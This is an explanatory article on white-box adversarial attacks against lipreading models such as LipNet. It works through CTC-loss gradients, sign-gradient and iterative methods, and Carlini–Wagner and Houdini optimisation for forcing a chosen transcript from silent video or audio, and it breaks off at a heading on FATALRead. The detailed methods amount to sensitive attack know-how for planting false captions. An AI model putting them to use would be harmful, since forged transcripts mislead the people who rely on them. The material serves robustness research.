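# White-box adversarial attacks on end-to-end lipreading models: how far an attacker can choose the transcript

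## What does an end-to-end lipreading model do, and what counts as an attack on it?

A lipreading model is a neural network that takes silent video of a person speaking and produces text of what the person said, a task also called visual speech recognition. Older systems measured the shape of the mouth in one stage and guessed words from the measurements in another, separately designed stage. An end-to-end model replaces both stages with a single network trained as a whole, from pixels to letters. This lets a program work backwards through the network and calculate how the probability of any given text would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. Training relies on this kind of calculation, and so does an adversarial attack, which is a small, deliberate change to a network's input that makes its output wrong. Someone with a copy of a lipreading model can compute changes to a video,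 often too faint for a viewer to notice, that push the output toward words the speaker never said.

How freely the attacker can choose those words depends on how the model gets from pixels to text.

### One clip through LipNet

In *LipNet*, Assael, Shillingford and colleagues (2016) described the first network, as far as they knew, to turn video of a mouth into whole sentences end to end. LipNet is small and old, but they documented every layer, so it is easy to follow from start to finish.

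Its clips come from the GRID corpus. Cooke, Barker and colleagues (2006), in *An audio-visual corpus for speech perception and automatic speech recognition*, recorded 34 people speaking 1,000 sentences each, in a booth, under even light and against a plain blue background. Every sentence has six words in a fixed order: a command (bin, lay, place, set), a colour (blue, green, red, white), a preposition (at, by, in, with), a letter, a digit from zero to nine, and an adverb (again, now, please, soon). The corpus leaves out W because it is the only letter whose name has more than one syllable, so 25 letters remain. This allows 4 × 4 × 4 × 25 × 10 × 4 = 64,000 sentences. Each clip lasts three seconds at 25 frames per second, or 75 frames.

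Before a clip of someone saying "set blue by A four please" reaches the network, a face detector and a landmark finder locate the mouth in every frame, and a geometric transformation cuts out a crop 100 pixels wide and 50 high. GRID's video frames measure 360 × 288 pixels in the normal version, according to the University of Sheffield's *The GRID audiovisual sentence corpus*, so most of the picture is discarded. The network receives 75 crops with three colour values per pixel, which gives an attacker 1,125,000 numbers to alter.

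LipNet first applies three layers of spatiotemporal convolution. An ordinary convolution slides a small grid of weights across an image and records how well each patch matches a pattern. A spatiotemporal convolution also covers neighbouring frames, so it can detect lips closing as well as closed lips. Each filter in LipNet spans three frames, so after three layers the features for each frame depend on seven frames. A pooling step after each layer shrinks the picture by keeping only the strongest response in each small block.

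Two recurrent layers follow. A recurrent layer reads the frames in order and keeps a memory of what it has read. LipNet's recurrent layers read the clip in both directions, so the features at every frame depend on the entire clip, and changing a pixel in the first second can alter a letter in the third second. A last layer converts the features at each frame into probabilities for 28 symbols, which are the 26 letters, the space and a "blank".

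| Stage in LipNet | Output for each of the 75 frames |
|---|---|
| Mouth crop | 3 colours × 50 × 100 pixels |
| First convolution and pooling | 32 feature maps of 12 × 25 |
| Second convolution and pooling | 64 feature maps of 6 × 12 |
| Third convolution and pooling | 96 feature maps of 3 × 6 |
| Two recurrent layers | 512 numbers |
| Final layer | 28 probabilities |

The network's output is thus a table of 75 rows and 28 columns, whereas the sentence has 25 characters including spaces. Once a symbol is picked for every frame, connectionist temporal classification (CTC) turns the resulting string into text by merging each run of the same symbol into one and then deleting the blanks. With an underscore for the blank, "sss_e_tt" becomes "set". The network can output a blank when no new letter is due. A blank is also needed between double letters, such as the e's in "green", which would otherwise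 merge.

CTC defines the probability of a text as the sum of the probabilities of all the frame-by-frame labellings that reduce to it. Assael and colleagues give the example of the word "am" in a three-frame clip, which five labellings produce: "aam", "amm", "_am", "a_m" and "am_". Because CTC counts them all, nobody has to mark which frame belongs to which letter for training. An attacker doesn't have to either, since any labelling that reduces to the chosen sentence will do.

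To produce the final text, LipNet uses a beam search, which keeps the 200 most promising partial texts as it moves through the table. It scores them partly with a small language model that predicts each character from the ones before it. The search and the language model sit outside the trained network, so the label "end-to-end" is slightly loose. Without the language model, LipNet's word error rate on unfamiliar speakers rises modestly, from 11.4% to 13.6%.

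*Target Speaker Lipreading by Audio-Visual Self-Distillation Pretraining and Speaker Adaptation* (2025) names two current alternatives to CTC for turning video features into sentences, the recurrent transducer and the attention-based encoder-decoder. An attention decoder writes one token (a letter or a piece of a word) at a time instead of labeling frames. At each step it computes a weighting over the video features, combines the weighted result with the tokens already written, and produces a probability for every possible next token. It repeats this until it produces a marker that ends the text. The length of the text is not tied to the number of frames, and every token influences the ones after it, so one wrong word early on can cause errors in the rest of the sentence. Some recent systems use a large language model to generate the text.

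### Why lipreading is ambiguous on clean video

Much of what distinguishes one speech sound from another happens out of sight. A speaker closes both lips to say "p", "b" or "m". These sounds differ in whether the vocal folds vibrate and whether air escapes through the nose. A camera facing the speaker records neither, so "pat", "bat" and "mat" look practically the same.

A viseme is a group of speech sounds that look alike on the lips. *The Lipreading Gap* (Jain and Harte, 2026) uses 22 visemes, including one for silence, and groups "f" with "v", and "k" with "g" and the "ng" of "sing". Assael and colleagues use a coarser grouping of 13. The boundaries are partly a matter of convention. For example, the first grouping puts the "th" of "think" with "t", "d" and "n", while the second puts it with the "th" of "this".

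This ambiguity occurs in GRID, where the names of the letters B and P differ only in their first sounds, which belong to the same viseme. The grammar allows either letter after any preposition, so the rest of the sentence doesn't show which one was spoken. When Assael and colleagues retrained LipNet to output speech sounds, almost all of its few mistakes were between sounds in the same viseme.

In ordinary speech, context supplies much of the information that the picture lacks, as an experiment by Jain and Harte on 2,189 isolated words shows. Human volunteers had already guessed at the same words. The best of the four models tested, the larger version of Auto-AVSR, had a word error rate of 65%, against 83% for the volunteers. But the models failed on different words, and their errors correlated more closely with how rare a word was in a standard training corpus (average rank correlation 0.35)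 than with how hard it was for humans to lipread (0.22). A text-only program, given the first three speech sounds of each word, named 41% of the words correctly.

The text a lipreading model produces seems to be partly a guess about what people tend to say, which the video only narrows. Jain and Harte go further and conclude that lipreading models rely primarily on language patterns and not on visual perception. That is somewhat stronger than the results support, because both correlations are modest and the text-only program received its three sounds without error, which no lipreader does.

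### Error rates and corpora

The usual score for a transcript is the word error rate (WER), which is the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions that would turn the output into the reference text, divided by the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "place green at B 4 now", the output "place green at P 4 now" contains one substitution, so its WER is 1/6, or about 17%. "Place green at P 4" also drops a word and scores 2/6, or about 33%. "Place green at the P 4" also adds a word and scores 3/6, or 50%. Because insertions count, a long output can score above 100%.

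In 2016 LipNet reached 95.2% word accuracy on GRID (a WER of 4.8%) when the test speakers also appeared in the training data. On four unseen speakers, its WER was 11.4%. For comparison, Assael and colleagues asked three hearing-impaired people who lipread to transcribe 300 clips after ten minutes of practice material, and their average WER was 47.7%. LipNet's results were striking at the time, but four of the six words in each GRID sentence have only four possible values.

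Lipreading experiments also use Lip Reading in the Wild (LRW), where the task is narrower still. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (Ma, Petridis and Pantic, 2019) describes LRW as having over half a million clips from BBC programmes, with more than 1,000 speakers. Each clip lasts 29 frames, a little over a second, and has one of 500 words at its centre. A model for LRW picks one of 500 labels rather than writing text, so even a perfect attack can only make it pick a different label.

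Current systems aim to transcribe any sentence in the language, which is called open-vocabulary lipreading. Their standard corpus is LRS3, a set of clips from TED and TEDx talks. *Curriculum-Based Noise Adaptation for Phoneme-to-Text Reconstruction in Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) gives its size as about 439 hours and more than 151,000 utterances, compared with about 224 hours for LRS2, a sister corpus from BBC television. *GLip* (2025) reports a WER of 30.1% on LRS3 for a new design. In *AVSRBench*, Jain and Harte (2026) measured 19.10% for a version of Auto-AVSR trained on 3,448 hours of video, and 31.14% for a version trained on about half as much.

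Lipreading models work well on material that resembles their training data and much worse on other material, so comparing these figures with LipNet's doesn't show that the field has gone backwards. Jain and Harte also ran the 19.10% model on GRID, which it had never trained on, and got a WER of 66.53%. Another model in the same test, AV-HuBERT, turned "place blue in b 7 please" into "but it's blue and pizzaval bees", which is a WER of 100% by the arithmetic above, even though "blue" is correct. On silent video from Zoom conversations, the 19.10% model's WER was 110%.

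Lipreading models make mistakes even on unaltered video, so a wrong transcript alone doesn't show that an attack succeeded. If LipNet's errors on unfamiliar speakers were independent from word to word, about half of its six-word sentences would contain an error without any attack. An experimenter has to compare the output under attack with the output on the clean clip.

### What counts as an attack

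Someone might attack a lipreading model to plant a false caption or to protect privacy. Planting a caption means making particular words appear in the transcript. Assael and colleagues list security among the applications of machine lipreading, and where footage has no sound, a reader has little to check the transcript against. Someone who wants to keep software from recovering a conversation from silent video can settle for any transcript that doesn't reveal what was said. Similarly, for sound, *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes added noise that made a speech recogniser transcribe nothing at all.

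A white-box attack assumes that the attacker knows the model's architecture and its weights, the numbers set during training, and can therefore compute gradients. A gradient lists, for each pixel value, how much the output would change if that value changed slightly. The white-box assumption is realistic for models whose weights have been released. Jain and Harte ran all their tests on checkpoints that the models' developers had released, and anyone who can obtain those files has white-box access. The assumption fails for a lipreading service whose operator keeps the weights private.

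Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds when the output is wrong in any way. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a target transcript in advance. A fully targeted attack succeeds only when the output matches the target word for word, while a partially targeted attack succeeds when the output is close enough. Ma and colleagues, who attacked models that use sound as well as video, set the threshold for "close enough" at a WER of 50%. This WER is measured against the target, not what the speaker said, so a lower value means a more successful attack.

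The 50% WER threshold is lenient on GRID. An attack needs to get only three of the six words right, and two sentences drawn at random from the GRID grammar already agree on three or more words about 8% of the time. They agree on all six once in 64,000 draws on average. Ma and colleagues also state the rule in two slightly different ways. Their text allows a WER of "up to 50%", which permits three wrong words in a six-word sentence, while the captions to their results say "less than 50%", which permits only two.

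The last part of the definition limits the size of the change. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the clip with a video of someone else saying the target sentence. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, usually written as the Greek letter epsilon, and measure the perturbation (the attacker's changes to the pixels) with a norm, a rule that expresses all the changes as one number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or Euclidean distance.

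The L-infinity and L2 norms can rank the same perturbations in opposite order. Video commonly stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Shifting every one of the 1,125,000 values in a LipNet clip by 2 gives an L-infinity norm of 2 and an L2 norm of about 2,121. Shifting just one value by 100 makes both norms 100. An L-infinity budget of 4 allows the first change, which faintly alters the whole clip, but not the second, which discolours one pixel in one frame.

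Neither norm measures what a viewer would notice, though the budget is used as a proxy for it. Ma and colleagues set video budgets of 4, 8 and 16 on the 0-to-255 scale for single words, but dropped 16 for whole sentences because the changes to the clips had become very perceptible. The scale matters when comparing experiments, because many programs divide pixel values by 255 before processing, which turns a budget of 4 into roughly 0.016.

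## How do gradients turn a chosen sentence into changes in pixels?

Suppose a clip shows someone saying "set blue by A four please", and an attacker wants the transcript "place red at C zero again". The attacker starts from the clean clip and changes the pixels a little at a time, because no formula gives the pixels that would produce that transcript. At each step, the attacker uses gradients to find which pixel changes make the target transcript more probable.

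Write x for the clean clip, δ (delta) for the perturbation, f for the model and t for the target transcript. Let L be a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the target little probability. The attacker's problem is then to

minimise L(f(x + δ), t), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε, and every entry of x + δ between 0 and 255.

The limit on δ is the L-infinity budget, and the limit on x + δ ensures that the result is still a video. Ma and colleagues used the same objective for a model that takes both video and sound. The attacker's problem is similar to training, except that the attacker adjusts the clip instead of the weights.

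In an untargeted attack, the attacker instead raises the loss on the true text. This is easier but may achieve little. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner point out in *Audio Adversarial Examples* that making a speech recogniser transcribe "test sentence" as "test sentense" hardly helps an adversary.

### The gradient of a sentence

For a model trained with CTC, the obvious loss is the one used in training. The probability of a frame-by-frame labelling π is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, and CTC adds these products up over all the labellings that reduce to the target:

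P(t | x) = Σ_π Π_i y_i(π_i)

Here y_i(k) is the probability the model assigns to symbol k in frame i. The CTC loss is −ln P(t | x), which is zero when the target is certain and grows without limit as the target's probability approaches zero.

The sum can be very long. There are about 10²⁹ ways to spread the 25 characters of "Set blue by A four please" over LipNet's 75 frames. Dynamic programming computes the sum without listing them all. The program moves through the clip frame by frame and stores, for each position in the text, the total probability of all the partial labellings that have reached it. Labellings at the same position can continue in the same ways, so the program does the remaining calculation once for all of them.

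The last layer of the network gives each symbol in each frame an unbounded score, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits for a frame into probabilities that add up to one. The gradient of the CTC loss with respect to the logit of symbol k in frame i is

y_i(k) − s_i(k)

where s_i(k) is the share of the target's probability that comes from labellings with symbol k in frame i. This follows from the sum above. Raising the logit by a tiny amount h multiplies the probability of each labelling that uses k in that frame by about 1 + h(1 − y_i(k)), and the probability of every other labelling by about 1 − h·y_i(k). Adding these up, ln P rises by h(s_i(k) − y_i(k)), and the loss falls by the same amount.

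In a simple three-frame example, the only symbols are "a", "b" and the blank, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 in every frame. The model reads this clip as "b", and the attacker wants "a". With an underscore for the blank, six labellings reduce to "a": "a__", "_a_", "__a", "aa_", "_aa" and "aaa". (The labelling "a_a" gives "aa".) Each has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so P is 0.006 and the loss is 5.12.

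Three of the six labellings have "a" in the first frame and the other three have a blank there. All six are equally probable, so "a" and the blank each have a share of one half.

| Symbol in the first frame | Probability | Share of the target's probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| b | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| blank | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The attacker lowers the loss by moving each logit against its gradient, so the logit for "b" should fall while those for "a" and the blank rise equally. In the second frame, the gradient is larger in magnitude for "a" (−0.57) than for the blank (−0.23) because four of the six labellings have an "a" there. The sum over labellings therefore favours placing the letter in this middle frame.

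Suppose the attack continues until every frame has probabilities of 0.6 for "a", 0.2 for "b" and 0.2 for the blank. The probabilities of the six labellings now add up to 0.432, and the loss is 0.84. Greedy decoding picks the most probable symbol in each frame, which gives "aaa", and then reduces the string to "a", so the attack has succeeded even though the loss is well above zero.

An untargeted attack on the same clip would raise the loss on the true text, "b", which the model already gives a probability of 0.664. In the first frame, the gradients of that loss are only 0.10 for "a", −0.08 for "b" and −0.02 for the blank, because the predicted probabilities almost match the shares. In a model with more letters, any letter absent from every labelling of the true text would have a gradient equal to its current probability. Raising the loss therefore tends to push the model towards the errors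 it is already closest to making. In lipreading, those errors often involve letters that look alike on the lips, such as B and P in GRID.

An attacker can't set the logits directly, so the attack needs gradients with respect to the pixels. LipNet outputs 75 × 28 = 2,100 logits for a clip. Starting from the gradients at these logits, backpropagation applies the chain rule layer by layer, through the recurrent layers and then the convolutions, to compute one gradient for each of the 1,125,000 pixel values. This computation takes one forward and one backward pass.

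The calculation must also include any rescaling of the pixel values. Assael and colleagues subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation, both measured on the training clips. A change of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale then changes the network's input by about 0.14 in the red channel and 0.17 in the blue channel. An attacker who left out this step would misjudge the size of both the gradients and the budget.

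### One step, and why small changes add up

The cheapest attack uses the gradient once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by the full budget and takes only the direction from the gradient. In the targeted version,

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t))

where ∇L(x, t) is the list of pixel gradients. If making a value brighter would raise the loss on the target, the attacker makes it darker by ε, and the reverse. In the untargeted version, the loss is the one on the true text and the minus becomes a plus.

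The sign rule is the best possible choice if the loss is linear, meaning that each pixel's effect stays the same however far it and the other pixels move. Every pixel then lowers the loss by ε times the size of its gradient, and the total is

change in loss ≈ −ε · ‖∇L(x, t)‖₁

where the L1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values.

For a clip the size of LipNet's, this sum has 1,125,000 terms. Suppose an attacker has a budget of 4 and has to lower the loss by 50. The average gradient need only be 50 / (4 × 1,125,000), or about 0.000011. Changing one value by 4 would then lower the loss by only about 0.00004, but all the changes together would lower it by 50.

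Random noise of the same size does far less, because about half of its changes push the loss the wrong way. If all the gradients in this example were equally large, random changes of plus or minus 4 would typically move the loss by about 0.05, up or down. The attacker's perturbation would move it roughly a thousand times as far. A model can therefore tolerate visible camera noise and still fail under a fainter perturbation computed for it.

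Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this accumulation explains adversarial examples in general. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight size of m, an attacker who changes each input by at most ε can shift the output by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of inputs. They tested the idea on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The sign method is exact for such models, and a budget of a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A much smaller budget, 0.007 on the network's input scale, changed the output of GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs, on the example image they printed. That budget matches the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image.

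However, the effect can grow more slowly than the number of pixels. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for many standard architectures, before training, the L1 norm of the gradient grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Networks with more inputs usually start with smaller weights, which offsets part of the gain. By this result, doubling the height and width of the mouth crop would double the effect of a given budget rather than quadruple it. This is only a rough guide to how a trained lipreading model would behave.

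The gradients in a lipreading model are unlikely to be equally large across pixels and frames. Assael and colleagues used a modified form of backpropagation to map which pixels affected LipNet's output. For the word "please", the response was strong while the speaker pressed the lips together for the "p", fell considerably during the long vowel, and returned as the mouth moved towards the final "z". An attacker can therefore probably achieve more by changing pixels around the lips while the mouth is moving than by making the same change to a patch of cheek. The sign method changes both areas equally, so it wastes some of the distortion on the cheek.

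The linear estimate becomes less reliable as the perturbation grows. In the three-frame example, multiplying the starting gradients by the total changes in the logits gives a predicted fall in loss of 6.49, from 5.12 to −1.38. This is impossible, because a loss of −1.38 would mean a probability of almost 4. The true final loss is 0.84. The gradients shrink as the target becomes more probable, so each further change lowers the loss by less than the starting gradients predict.

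This example contains only the CTC loss and the softmax. Inside the network, a pixel's effect also depends on how the other pixels have changed. Carlini and Wagner found that this kind of dependence matters in DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser built on LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent layer. Goodfellow and colleagues had thought that networks behave linearly enough for it to matter little, and they counted LSTMs among the designs that are nearly linear on purpose. In Carlini and Wagner's attacks, single steps could make the transcript wrong but were ineffective for forcing a chosen phrase. In the clip they plotted, a step along the sign direction lowered the CTC loss faster at first than a step towards a known adversarial example, but the loss then levelled off and the step never reached the target, while the other path did. They attributed this to the sound preprocessing and the many rounds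 of recurrent computation. LipNet has no sound preprocessing, but its recurrent layers run over 75 frames, so one step will probably not produce a chosen sentence there either.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation more directly, concluding that its underlying assumption is false. Many networks are made up of linear pieces, and the slope changes at the boundaries between them. The paper found that clean images and their adversarial versions lie on different pieces, and that the sign direction crosses more boundaries than a random direction does. But the slope may change only a little at each boundary, so counting the boundaries doesn't show how far off the linear estimate is. The estimate still helps an attacker choose the next small step, but it poorly predicts the combined effect of all the steps.

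### Repeated steps inside the budget

The natural remedy is to take a small step, recompute the gradient and step again. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, described this as the basic iterative method. With a target, each step is

x_(n+1) = Clip(x_n − α · sign(∇L(x_n, t)))

where α is the step size. The Clip function moves any value that is more than ε away from the original back to the edge of the budget, and any value below 0 or above 255 back into range. A pixel that was 100 in the clean clip can therefore never leave the range 96 to 104 under a budget of 4, however many steps the attacker takes. A pixel that was 2 can only move between 0 and 6.

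Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by 1 per step. For a budget of ε, they used ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was smaller, which gives 5 steps for a budget of 4 and 20 for a budget of 16. They compared the methods on all 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard image collection, using a classifier called Inception v3. One untargeted step halved the classifier's accuracy even with a budget of 2. Increasing the budget to about 32 had almost no further effect, and accuracy approached zero only at 128, when people could no longer recognise the pictures either. At budgets below 48, the iterated attack reduced accuracy more than the single step did, and with finer changes.

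A targeted version of the attack aimed for the class ranked least likely, so the model might label a dog as an aeroplane. This made the model misclassify most images, even at fairly small perturbation budgets. But the comparison measured how often the model still chose the correct class, not how often it chose the target class.

Ma and colleagues made a similar comparison on an audio-visual model that recognises single words from LRW. The attack was untargeted and altered both sound and picture, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the video. With the smallest budgets, one step reduced accuracy from 97.20% to 38.27%, and the iterated attack reduced it to 0.07%. The iterated attack also changed the video less, with an L2 distortion of 0.67 against 0.87. One likely reason is that the gradient for a pixel can change sign between steps, so the pixel moves back and ends up short of the limit.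 The single-step method moves every pixel to the limit, even where the first gradient was misleading.

Iteration makes better use of a fixed perturbation budget ε but takes several times the computation. It doesn't search for the smallest change that works, and the attacker still has to choose ε in advance. The attack fails if ε is too small, and the perturbation may be more visible than necessary if ε is too large.

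### Searching for a smaller change

To find a small perturbation, the attacker can make its size part of the objective. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), an earlier paper by Carlini and Wagner on image classifiers, minimises

size of δ + c · L(x + δ, t)

where c sets how much distortion the attacker will accept for a given reduction in loss. If c is too small, the cheapest solution is to leave the image almost unchanged and miss the target. If c is too large, the attack succeeds but distorts the image more than necessary. On handwritten digits, with the loss that worked best, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, at the price of larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran the attack repeatedly and searched for the smallest c that worked. The resulting distortion was within 5% of the best they could find in 70% of cases.

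They solved the problem with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and sets the step size separately for each variable. Plain gradient descent found equally good solutions but took longer. Adam's running averages can interfere with clipping, because clipping changes a pixel after Adam has set it. An attacker can avoid this by writing each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimising w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any value of w gives a valid pixel.

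Penalising the L-infinity norm in this way causes trouble, because the norm depends only on the value that has changed most. When the optimiser reduces that change, another value becomes the largest, and the search can oscillate without settling. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner avoided this by penalising the squared L2 norm and putting a separate cap, τ, on the largest change:

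1. Start with a generous cap and minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · L(x + δ, t) until the model outputs the target.
2. Lower the cap and continue from the perturbation already found.
3. Repeat until the optimiser can no longer reach the target, and keep the last perturbation that worked.

This attack takes far more computation than the sign methods. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 iterations, and one adversarial recording took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes each when they computed ten at once. But the attack estimates the smallest change that works for each clip and target, whereas a fixed budget gives only a success or a failure. The estimate is an upper limit, because a better optimiser might succeed with a smaller change.

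### From Houdini to exact sentences

In 2017 it was uncertain whether any of this could force a chosen sentence. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, reported what they called the first successful attack on a deep speech recogniser. They noted that an attacker who wants to ruin a transcript cares about the word error rate (WER), but the gradients come from the CTC loss, and the two need not rise together. The WER can't supply gradients because it counts whole words, so a tiny change in the input usually leaves it unchanged.

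Their Houdini loss multiplies the WER by a smooth factor. Let g(t) be the model's score for the target and g(ŷ) its score for the text it currently outputs. The loss is

Pr[g(t) − g(ŷ) < γ] × WER(ŷ, t)

where γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. When the model scores its current output far above the target, the probability is close to 1 and the loss is close to the WER. Unlike the WER, the probability changes smoothly with the scores, so it has a gradient. Lowering the loss raises the target's score and reduces the score of the current output.

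Cisse and colleagues first tested untargeted attacks on a model similar to DeepSpeech 2, using 2,620 recordings of people reading aloud. With the tightest limit on changes to the audio, the Houdini loss produced a word error rate 2.3 times as high as the CTC loss did. In a listening test with 100 altered recordings and about 100 people, listeners could distinguish 53.73% from the originals, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

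The targeted attacks worked much less well. When the target sounded very different from the original, the model's output was wrong but not necessarily similar to the target. Cisse and colleagues had more success with targets that sounded like the original, but neither of the two examples they printed matches its target exactly. In one, the speaker said "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", the target was "a green thank saint frenzier", and the model wrote "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". The WER against the target is 60%, which would miss even the lenient 50% threshold that Ma and colleagues later used. In the other example it is 125%. Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks seemed much harder on speech than on the vision systems they had also attacked, where they could make a model detect a lying person in a photograph of a standing one.

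They don't explain the difference, but their formulas suggest a possible reason. They describe the score of a text as the sum over all its labellings. Taken literally, this is the probability of the text, not its logarithm. The gradient of a very small probability is also very small, so the current output dominates the calculation. In the three-frame example, more than 95% of the push on the logit of "a" in the first frame would come from making "b" less probable rather than making "a" more probable. The imbalance would be far greater for a full sentence that sounds nothing like the original. The attack would then mostly drive the model away from the true text rather than toward the target, which matches what Cisse and colleagues saw.

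The CTC loss avoids this problem by taking the logarithm of the target's probability, which divides the gradient by that probability. The gradient therefore stays large even when the target sentence is improbable. In the example, the gradients of −0.4, 0.8 and −0.4 could be just as large if P were much smaller than 0.006.

Carlini and Wagner's 2018 audio attack minimised this loss with the penalty, the shrinking cap and the thousands of steps described above. It also differentiated through the sound preprocessing, so that the gradients reached the raw samples of the recording. Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each, and counted a success only if DeepSpeech's output matched the target exactly. All 1,000 attempts succeeded. In an example that accompanies *Audio Adversarial Examples*, DeepSpeech transcribes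 an altered recording of "without the dataset the article is useless" as "okay google browse to evil dot com".

The 100% success rate covers only targets that were theoretically possible for the recording. CTC limits how long a transcript can be, and Carlini and Wagner excluded anything longer. The amount of distortion also varied widely. They measured it in decibels, comparing the largest change with the loudest sample in the recording. The average was −31 dB, but the 95% interval ran from −45 dB, where the largest change is less than a hundredth of the loudest sample, to −15 dB, where it is more than a sixth.

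| What Carlini and Wagner forced DeepSpeech to output | Mean distortion | Largest change relative to the loudest sample |
|---|---|---|
| A random wrong sentence, using the CTC loss | −31 dB | about 1/35 |
| The same, using a refined loss | −38 dB | about 1/79 |
| Text at the maximum rate of 50 characters per second | −18 dB | about 1/8 |
| A sentence from a clip of classical music | −20 dB | 1/10 |
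| Nothing at all | below −45 dB | less than 1/175 |

Longer targets were harder to produce, and each extra character required about 0.1 dB more distortion. Longer recordings seemed to make a given target easier. Carlini and Wagner suggest that a long recording gives the attacker more sounds to work with, so the attacker can keep the useful ones and suppress the rest. In a short recording, the attacker has to create sounds that weren't there. The small amount of distortion needed to produce an empty transcript fits this explanation.

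The refined loss in the table addresses a problem with the CTC loss, which keeps rewarding higher certainty in letters the model already gets right. If the target is "ABCD" and the model outputs "ABCX", only the last letter needs to change, but minimising the CTC loss also makes the "A" more certain. In the three-frame example, the final probabilities already decode to "a", yet the gradient for "a" in the first frame is still −0.12. An optimiser following that gradient would keep changing the input and adding distortion.

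Carlini and Wagner replaced the CTC loss with a margin for each frame, adapted from their work on images:

max(highest score of any other symbol − score of the wanted symbol, 0)

Their paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, but the order here fits their explanation and their earlier formula. The margin is zero once the wanted symbol leads in a frame, so the optimiser works only on the frames where it doesn't yet lead. They also gave each frame its own value of c, because some characters were harder to force than others, and a single value high enough for the hardest would distort the easy frames needlessly.

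Computing a margin requires knowing which symbol belongs in each frame, and CTC was designed to work without that information. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran the CTC attack first, read off the labelling it produced, and held that labelling fixed while using the margins to reduce the distortion. The average distortion fell by 7 dB, so the largest change was less than half its previous size.

The margins guarantee the target only under greedy decoding. With a beam search, which adds up the probabilities of several labellings, the output was often closer to the target than to the original but did not match it exactly. LipNet uses a beam search with a language model, so an attacker using margins on it would have to check the final transcript and might need a larger perturbation. The plain CTC loss suits a beam search better because it raises the total probability of the sentence, but it does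 not account for the language model, which could favour another text.

After Houdini, Carlini and Wagner switched to a different loss, took many more steps than a sign method normally uses, and worked on the raw sound. They also attacked a different model with different recordings, so it is hard to tell which change mattered most. Neither paper reports a run with the Houdini loss and thousands of Adam steps, or one with the CTC loss and only a handful of steps. Single steps failed on DeepSpeech, which suggests that repeated optimisation was essential, and the gradient of the logarithm is a good reason to think the loss helped. But both experiments used only sound, which carries distinctions between speech sounds that a silent video of the lips doesn't.

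## What have attacks on silent video achieved?

Researchers have published at least two attacks on models that work from silent video alone. In 2020 Mahir Jethanandani and Derek Tang, of the University of California, Berkeley, presented an attack on LipNet, which writes whole sentences. In 2022 Gupta, Gupta and Rahtu published FATALRead, an attack on models that recognise single words. Attacks can give very different amounts of control over the output, and FATALRead targeted a kind of model that is much easier to attack.

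### The attack on LipNet

Jethanandani and Tang's *Adversarial Attacks Against LipNet* is the closest match to the question of forged transcripts, because LipNet uses no audio and is trained with CTC. The programme of IEEE's *3rd Deep Learning and Security Workshop* (2020) lists it as a recorded talk on 21 May 2020. The workshop refereed submissions and limited them to six pages plus references. The paper is on pages 15 to 19 of the proceedings, according to the *41st SP 2020* (2020) entry in the computer science bibliography dblp.

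Neither record includes an abstract. The records show that two researchers attacked a sentence-level lipreading model, but not which gradient methods they compared, how they chose their targets or how often LipNet's output matched a target exactly. The title could describe an attack that forces any sentence in the GRID grammar or one that only garbles the transcript.

"Similarity" figures in work of this kind are easy to misread because they can describe either the input or the output. The abstract of *Audio Adversarial Examples*, which concerns sound only, describes the altered recording as "over 99.9% similar" to the original. This figure refers to the waveform, and the transcript is supposed to be completely different.

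Carlini and Wagner probably calculated the 99.9% similarity from power, which grows with the square of the amplitude. That would explain why the figure is so high even though the largest change in that experiment was, on average, about 1/35 of the loudest sample. The square of 1/35 is about 0.08%, which leaves a similarity of 99.92%.

The same arithmetic makes almost any video attack look faint. If every pixel value changes by 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, the squared change is 0.025% of the squared maximum, so the clip counts as 99.97% similar to the original. At a budget of 16, which Ma and colleagues found too visible for whole sentences, the similarity is still at least 99.6%. A video similarity above 99% is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone would notice the attack, and no evidence about the transcript.

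A figure that describes the transcript is much more informative, but it still doesn't give the rate of exact matches. Suppose an attack on 25-character sentences gets 99% of the characters right on average. If the errors are concentrated in a few clips, as many as 99% of the transcripts could be exact. If each faulty transcript has only one wrong character, 75% are exact. One wrong character can matter a good deal in GRID, where "place red at C zero again" and "place red at G zero again" are 96% identical but refer to different positions.

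A useful report of an attack on LipNet would give at least the number of clips and targets, the rule for choosing targets, the perturbation budget in pixel values, and the share of final transcripts that match the target word for word. It would also need to name the decoder, since a beam search can change the final text.

### FATALRead and single words

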